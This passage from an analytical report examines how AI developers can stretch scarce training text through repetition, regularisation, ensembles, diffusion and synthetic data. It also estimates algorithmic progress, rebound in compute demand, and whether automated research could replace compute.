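These measurements still support the 2028 forecast's allowance for repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, five passes are equivalent to one pass over 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as much unique text, the same factor as in the forecast. At 300 tokens per parameter, ten passes are equivalent to 5.5 times as much, slightly above the forecast's upper limit of 5.

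The largest model in these measurements had only 361 million parameters, and larger ones may tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text fixed in a separate experiment, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. The best number hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. A laboratory that has used all the public text and keeps building larger models is also working with a fixed amount of unique text.

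Another reason for caution is that a factor of 3 may be too high for mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Most leading models have this design. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a Berkeley lecture, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) says that the performance of such models suffers after about two passes through the text, because each part of the model sees only a fraction of it. In experiments discussed below, these models also handled heavy repetition worst.

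### Buying data with compute

Developers can make memorising harder with techniques called regularisation. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model trained on only 200 million tokens of web text could get if compute were unlimited. With the usual settings, more passes over the text eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models were always better.

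Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, improved the results further. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what ordinary training would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised this figure to 5.17 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

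The approach uses a lot of compute. Training the five models for about 16 passes each took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens. Applying the same ratio to the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web would give 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 150 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. At that scale, developers could run only a reduced version, with smaller gains.

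In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute that ensembles need by saving many versions of a model during a few long training runs. Each new version also learns from the predictions of the previous one. With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, the method matched an ordinary ensemble's result after 56 passes instead of 256. At 960 passes, it matched a standard small-scale recipe trained on 12.9 times as much text, though the ordinary ensemble had already matched the recipe with about 10 times as much. Those 960 passes took around 10²¹ FLOP, enough compute for a compute-optimal run on 59 billion fresh tokens, nearly 600 times the text used in the experiment.

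Another approach changes what the model has to predict. In training a diffusion language model, the program hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The hidden tokens differ on every pass, so the model rarely gets the same exercise twice. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. They estimated *R*\* at about 500 for the diffusion models, which would make 100 passes worth about 91 times the unique text. For ordinary models, the same formula gives a limit of 16.4 times the unique text, however many passes they make.

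Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and it overtook an ordinary model trained in the same way. Mixtures of experts that predicted the next token were the weakest models in their tests of training on repeated data.

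Diffusion is a poor choice when text is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in single-pass training, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the best diffusion model for a given compute budget needs two to five times as much text as the best ordinary model. They also estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters could make 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse, but they extrapolated this from much smaller datasets.

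Part of the reported advantage of diffusion came from comparing it with ordinary models trained with too little weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that diffusion did better under the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. That is roughly a tie, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

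The hidden words seem to account for most of what is left. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) gave an ordinary next-token model inputs with words hidden at random, and its results were almost the same as those of a full diffusion model. Xu and colleagues also hid words in the inputs of models that already had strong weight decay. They estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it required processing each batch twice.

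| Method | Unique tokens | Worth in text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.1 times |
| Strong weight decay, five models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Saved versions of a few runs (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 12.9 times |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 500 million | Over 3 times |
| Random gaps added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times |

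A developer can't multiply these gains together, because the studies use different baselines and the methods partly do the same job. The datasets are also tiny. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the gain will persist with more data, but the usable web is more than 60,000 times larger. If a fivefold gain held at that scale and developers could pay for the compute, data would run out in early 2030 instead of spring 2028.

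The results for repeated text also weaken one argument for continued progress. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds separate penalties for a small model and a small dataset, so it implies a larger model helps just as much when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for having little text grew with model size. If so, building ever larger models on a fixed dataset would help less than estimates based on that formula suggest.

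### Text written by models

Synthetic data can be new material or a new version of existing text. Microsoft's Phi models relied on new material, such as textbooks and exercises written by a larger model. According to Tramel, the first Phi model trained on only about 7 billion synthetic tokens and solved about half the problems on a programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-4, from 2024, used about 400 billion. This approach is hard to take much further because someone has to list everything a model should know. Later Phi models went back to including web text.

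Rewriting avoids the problem because the web already contains the knowledge. A small model turns a rambling forum post into a clear explanation, or an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. Tramel describes an experiment in which 85 billion rewritten tokens were as useful as 300 billion tokens from the original web collection. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

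Unlike ensembles, rewriting can save compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, compared with six for training on it. Producing 1.9 trillion tokens with a model of 12 billion parameters therefore takes

$$2 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about 15% of the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters on all of Nemotron-CC. In another comparison, 23 billion tokens from a rewritten dataset called BeyondWeb trained a model as well as 180 billion ordinary web tokens. Even with the cost of rewriting, the total compute was only 14% as much. Some of this gain may come from choosing better pages to rewrite.

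These figures show that a model reaches a given level sooner, which saves compute, but the model might still stop improving at the same point. They therefore don't directly show how much new text rewriting can replace for a developer who has run out. Comparisons between rewriting and repetition are more relevant. Moonshot AI found that one pass over ten different rewritings of a text was at least as good as ten passes over a single rewriting. According to Tramel, models trained on text rewritten in several ways kept improving at 50 times the compute-optimal amount of data, while the gains from a single style flattened out. Varied rewriting therefore seems to raise the number of useful passes, although nobody has measured by how much at the scale of the whole web.

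Rewritten text can also supply only part of a dataset. A study of more than 1,000 models, which Tramel cites, found that synthetic text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times sooner. The amount of human text that rewritten text can replace therefore depends on how much human text is mixed with it, and rewritten text cannot supply facts that no one has written down.

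Problems with checkable answers can add information that was not in the original text. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the same task and three pass the tests. A developer who trains on those three is using programs that are better than the model's average, because running the tests provided information the model did not have. Phi-4's developers used a version of this method, in which a model wrote a problem for an existing piece of code and then solved that problem. They kept the pair if the solution matched the original code. Nvidia has produced 340 billion tokens of synthetic code, some of it by translating programs from one language to another. Developers can check a translation by running both versions.

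In self-play, a model can also generate its own challenges. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself. As it improved, so did its opponent, and the rules of Go determined who had won. A language model can set itself programming problems and test its answers by running the code. It can't test an essay or a business plan as easily.

### Whether models trained on model output get worse

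Training on synthetic text can make models lose the rare parts of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that this happened gradually when they trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and they called it model collapse. It happens because a finite sample tends to miss rare things. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the village can't pass information about it to later models.

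Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) changed one condition by keeping the human data and adding each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model only has to learn an average, and each new batch of data has a random error with variance *v*. If every generation learns only from the previous generation's output, the errors add up, and the variance after *k* generations is *kv*. If all earlier batches stay in the dataset, the newest is only 1/*k* of the total and shifts the average by only 1/*k* of its own error. The variance is then

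$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^{2}}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10*v* if new data replace the old and 1.55*v* if data accumulate.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do. They still have web archives from before chatbots existed, and they choose which synthetic text to add. But the calculation assumes batches of equal size. If AI text came to outnumber human text a hundred to one and developers sampled the web at random, the old text would make up too small a share of the training data to help much.

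The amount of AI text online is hard to establish. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites one study that found AI-generated material in 74% of new web pages and another that estimated 30% to 40% of all active web text was AI-generated. The first figure includes pages that are only partly AI-written. Satharasi and Iyengar also tried to estimate when collapse might begin by measuring how similar English Wikipedia articles had become to one another. Similarity was already rising steadily before the public had access to chatbots, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of AI text.

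Newer experiments are more encouraging about synthetic text that developers add deliberately. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was clearly better than the first and did about as well as they predicted an infinitely large model would if trained on the original text alone. The type of synthetic text also matters. Tramel reports that in the study of more than 1,000 models, rewritten web text caused no deterioration, but textbook-style material did when it made up a large share of the data.

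Developers who keep their human text and choose synthetic text carefully can therefore probably avoid collapse. But this doesn't show that synthetic text can replace fresh text, because the successful experiments needed human text in the mixture and most were small.

### Code, images, private text and expert writing

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of the text in an 84-billion-token dataset with Python code and tested the resulting models on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the text did no harm, so up to that point a token of code was about as useful as a token of text. With more code than that, performance fell quickly. They concluded that a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then make four passes over it, which would give eight times as many useful tokens.

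That works for a small dataset, but there isn't enough code to do the same for the web. The Stack, the openly licensed code they used, holds 3 terabytes. At about four bytes per token, that is 750 billion tokens, less than 1% of the usable text on the indexed web. Private companies hold more code but would have to agree to share it.

Images and video are much more plentiful. Epoch AI's estimate of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens for 2030 includes both. If each of those tokens were as useful as a text token, they would postpone the run-out date by between four months and almost five years. The range is wide partly because a developer can encode the same photograph as a hundred tokens or a thousand without adding any information. It is also uncertain how useful these tokens are compared with text. Video can show a model how a glass falls and breaks, which few people bother to write down,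 but it probably does little to improve the model's legal reasoning.

Private messages and social media posts are mostly out of reach, and there is far less text that owners might realistically license. Tramel roughly estimates 1 to 2 trillion tokens for forums such as Reddit and 0.1 to 1 trillion for news, books and academic publishing. Medical and legal collections are smaller still. Even 3 trillion tokens would add only 3% to the stock of usable web text and delay the run-out date by less than two weeks.

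Owners can still charge for this material (a later section covers prices) because its exchange rate is much higher for particular skills. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With repeated passes over the text and an ensemble of eight models, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 41%. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39%. The comparison favours the small dataset, because the larger run kept its original settings, and better settings alone had improved the 4-billion-token result by four points. Still, it suggests that a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve a particular skill.

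Ten thousand experts who each wrote 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would produce about 3 billion tokens annually. This is negligible compared with the web, but nearly as large as the mathematical dataset in this experiment. Paying experts to write is therefore a realistic way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but not to keep the largest datasets growing.

### From a shortage of text to a shortage of tasks

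In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program makes successful approaches more likely. The model produces most of the text itself, but the developer has to supply tasks, checkers, and often an environment, such as a copy of a software project where the model can run its code.

Moving training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduces the demand for text, because the compute-optimal dataset grows with the square root of compute. A laboratory that moves half of its compute needs about 30% less text, which delays the run-out date by nearly five months. Moving 90% would delay it by about 16 months.

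Unlike text, tasks stop being useful for training once a model can reliably solve them. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all attempts get the same score. If a model succeeds half the time, a group of 16 attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 include both, and if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% do. The useful tasks are therefore those the current model sometimes solves. This set changes as the model improves, so developers have to keep adding harder tasks.

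Developers need questions and reliable checkers for training, just as test designers do, so some of the evidence on supply comes from tests. Questions are easy to produce. Nvidia had one model write questions inspired by scientific texts and another answer them without seeing the source. This yielded 9 million examples across eight fields, according to Tramel. Nvidia added them to pre-training, where an occasional wrong answer does limited damage. Reliable checkers are harder to make. OpenAI found faulty checks in 59% of the 138 often-failed SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath, which specialists had written and vetted. Such faults matter more in training than in testing, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give them.

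Harder tasks also take longer to build, as METR found with its tests. They need environments that support days of work instead of minutes, and each attempt uses more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for these tasks, so there is no basis yet for predicting when they will run out.

Pre-training data still matters when a model is later trained with reinforcement learning. Tramel cites one study in which reinforcement learning mainly amplified patterns that a model had already picked up in pre-training. In another, researchers replaced a fifth of a trillion-token pre-training dataset with worked reasoning in mathematics, science and code. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, a model pre-trained with this material scored 32% on a programming test, and one pre-trained without it scored 13%.

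## Efficiency gains, rebound and research that needs compute

Repeated and synthetic text extend the supply of data, while efficiency gains reduce how much of an input developers need for the same result. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance nearly every year. Such gains postpone a run-out date only if developers and their customers don't use the savings to do more.

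Researchers measure these gains with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

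A developer who only wanted to reproduce last year's model could then do it with a third of the compute. If every developer did this once, the run-out date for compute would be delayed by ln 3/ln 5 years, or about eight months. Developers have mostly used the savings to train better models instead, so the gains have improved performance without delaying the date.

### When savings increase use

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case of rebound in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that more efficient engines would use up Britain's coal faster, contrary to many people's hopes, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironworks cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold.

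Economists call the extra use rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that compute is the only cost of answering a question with AI, and that efficiency improves by a factor *a*. Each question now takes 1/*a* as much compute and costs 1/*a* as much. With a constant elasticity, customers ask *a*^*e* times as many questions, so total compute use changes by

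$$a^{e} \times \frac{1}{a} = a^{\,e-1}$$

With *a* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, customers ask twice as many questions and compute use halves. With *e* = 1.5, they ask eight times as many and compute use doubles. At *e* = 1 the saving and the extra use cancel out.

Efficiency gains that continue every year change the growth rate of demand, which matters more than a one-time change. The last two columns of the table show how long compute use would take to reach 100 times its present level, assuming that efficiency triples every year and that use would grow 2.5-fold a year without any gains.

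| Elasticity | Compute use after one fourfold gain | Yearly growth with threefold gains | Years to reach 100 times present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A quarter | 0.8-fold | Never |
| 0.5 | Half | 1.4-fold | 12.5 |
| 1 | Unchanged | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | Double | 4.3-fold | 3.1 |

The rule overstates rebound if compute is only part of the price. If compute makes up 60% of the price, a fourfold efficiency gain lowers the price to 55% of what it was, not 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, compute use then falls by 39% instead of doubling. The rule also assumes that suppliers can provide more compute at the same price. When chips are scarce, use can't rise much, and the extra demand makes compute more expensive.

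Investors had to guess the elasticity of demand in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had built it on DeepSeek-V3 and said V3's final training run cost under $6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited Jevons and predicted that use would soar.

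Nadella's prediction has held up better, since chip sales and spending on data centres kept growing quickly. But demand might have grown that much without DeepSeek, just as railways would have raised demand for Scottish iron without better furnaces. If coal savings alone explained the tenfold increase, the elasticity would have been about 3.1, which is hard to believe.

The same problem affects the figures for AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A more recent summary by Epoch AI puts the fall in the cost of running a model at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Meanwhile, the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd (2026), in *Are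 the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Under the rebound rule, spending changes by the same factor as compute use. A 15-fold rise in revenue over two years would imply an elasticity of 1.6 if prices fell 9-fold a year, and 1.2 if they fell 900-fold a year. Both figures are probably too high, because some customers came for better models and this calculation counts their spending as a response to lower prices.

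In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of price on demand, using records from services that sell access to many models. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity is just above 1, so efficiency gains would leave compute use roughly unchanged. The elasticity is probably higher over several years, since companies need time to build products around cheaper AI, but nobody seems to have measured it.

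In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The efficiency gain did not leave chips idle, because demand for tokens appears to have grown even faster.

### How fast algorithms improve

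Estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used one fixed target, AlexNet's performance, and found that the compute needed to match it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated efficiency gains of about threefold a year, based on how well models predicted text after pre-training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a similar figure for a single target, the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The training time needed to reach that loss fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

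Loss does not reflect the later stages of training, which have improved a great deal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead used METR's time horizons, which reflect those stages. It subtracted the growth in time horizons that additional compute would explain and attributed the rest to algorithms, which gave an estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate of tenfold for all stages of training combined.

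The highest figures are for catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level another developer has already achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, estimated that this compute falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up know that the target is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. These advantages help the leader less, so a catch-up rate is better evidence of how quickly a capability spreads than of how quickly the best models improve.

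| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Pre-training (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Time horizons (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| General capability (Epoch AI, December 2025) | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Catch-up (MIRI) | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

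Measuring efficiency against a fixed target also leaves out the gains that first made a capability possible. Matching GPT-4 with the algorithms of 2012 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* argues that efficiency may therefore often improve faster before anyone has observed a capability than afterwards, when researchers can start measuring the gains.

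When text will run out depends partly on whether better algorithms save data or only compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats most progress as equivalent to having more data, so a shortage of text would matter less each year. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better material for the later stages of training. If Millidge is right, part of the measured efficiency gain came from better datasets and can't continue unless datasets keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering was probably a one-time boost, but that developers could supply more data for later training, perhaps with AI's help.

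### Gains that appear only at scale

A single yearly rate makes sense if an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in every training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes this in its main model. It also tested whether newer algorithms benefit more from scale by letting the exponents in the loss formula change over time. The fitted changes were tiny, and a version with only this kind of progress did about as badly as versions with no progress.

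*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by training models with older and newer methods at several scales. Much of the measured progress came from replacing older recurrent networks with the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as 1.5-fold progress a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over eleven years, the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 90 and the higher rate to about 24,000.

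The controlled comparison seems more convincing than the earlier fit, which estimated the effect from published results for models that differed in many ways. Its result also suggests a difficulty for research. Suppose a method saves nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A test at 10²¹ FLOP would show a twofold saving, which may not look worth pursuing. The saving would be 32-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer would need far more compute to discover it.

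If most gains are of this kind, a limit on compute prevents developers from using or finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first effect with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(*M*, *C*) × *C*, where *M* is the quality of the algorithms and *C* is training compute. With *C* = 100, raising *M* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows.

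They also give a reason to doubt that this would last. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have an incentive to look for methods that work well with the compute they had. Such methods may exist, but there is little evidence yet of how good they would be.

### If research itself needs compute

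Developers test new ideas by training models, so algorithmic progress may depend on compute even when the resulting gains apply at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what would happen if compute were the only input to this research. METR's time horizon, *Y*, depends on effective compute, *MC*. The algorithmic multiplier *M* improves at a rate

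$$\frac{dM}{dt} \propto M^{1-h} X^{\lambda}$$

where *X* is the compute spent on experiments, *λ* is the benefit of running more of them, and *h* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by *M* shows that the growth rate of *M* is proportional to *X*^*λ*/*M*^*h*. This can stay constant only if *M*^*h* grows as fast as *X*^*λ*, so in the long run *M* grows at *λ*/*h* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

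If experiments and training take constant shares of total compute, the growth rates satisfy

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{h}\right) g_C$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Everything in front of *g*_*C* is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The model therefore implies a larger slowdown than a calculation that assumes algorithms improve independently of compute. If compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year but algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is 26% slower on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, effective compute grows only 4.7-fold a year, which is 43% slower on the same scale.

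Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well over four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The time horizon levelled off somewhat at the top of the range, and two families are a small sample.

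They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute keeps growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this projection, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would be one year late and a milestone due in 2032 would be four years late.

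| Milestone | Delay in the main model | Delay if returns to compute diminish |
|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% reliability | 2 years | 7 years |
| One month, 50% reliability | 4 years | |
| One month, 80% reliability | 7 years | |

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. A more important assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues state openly, is that AI systems can't take over the research and make up for missing compute.

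### Whether automated researchers can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer who minimises costs raises the ratio of compute to labour by *σ* per cent. A common formula for research effort, with equal weights on experimental compute *X* and labour *L*, is

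$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows how much research effort grows if a laboratory adds AI researchers but keeps its compute for experiments fixed.

| Growth of research labour | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
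| 1,000-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

When *σ* is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where AI can do all the work of human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. With *σ* below 1 and fixed compute, this feedback soon stops adding research effort. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With *σ* above 1, progress can accelerate without limit if *λ*/*h* is greater than 1, meaning that the benefit of more research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to 1 to show whether this condition is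 met.

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), set *σ* at 1 and tested other values as a check. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

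Their other version of the model counts experiments instead of operations. Testing a method for the largest models may require an experiment near their size, and these models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. If training runs grow fivefold a year while the price of an operation falls by a factor of 1.35, an experiment of a fixed relative size costs 3.7 times as much each year. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments as these became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The estimate of *σ* in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

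The dispute therefore depends partly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that careful researchers could choose their experiments better or extrapolate from small ones. Gains that appear only at scale are harder to predict this way, so the evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the lower value of *σ*.

The measurement does not strongly support either value. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression for near-frontier experiments, and the estimate of *σ* reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. If 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments in 2024, as estimated,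 its research compute was nine times its training compute, not a third of it, though the two figures may define research differently.

Human work could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. More efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people are still needed to choose research directions, making coding agents more efficient may soon stop helping. The paper leaves modeling the compute needed for experiments to future work.

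### What a self-sustaining acceleration would require

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of *σ*. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_M}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

The ratio *g*_*M*/*g*_*R* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are estimated to have grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. *ε*_*R* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and *ε*_*C* is the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5. The condition then requires *ε*_*R* to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must increase research effort by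 more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual value is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain from a newer model, and ln 4 divided by 16 is 0.087, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and time saved on engineering doesn't speed up all research equally. The researchers therefore conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but that the effect was getting stronger.

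The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because it assumes threefold algorithmic progress, which is at the low end of the estimates. With sixfold progress and the other values unchanged, the threshold falls to 9.4%, and with tenfold progress it falls to 7.3%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

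Even if a laboratory crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

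Faster progress could also be limited to work that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up progress in algorithm design, coding and mathematics more than in skills such as judgement. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the skills that help with that research, so it could continue while the economic value of AI grew more slowly.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

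METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

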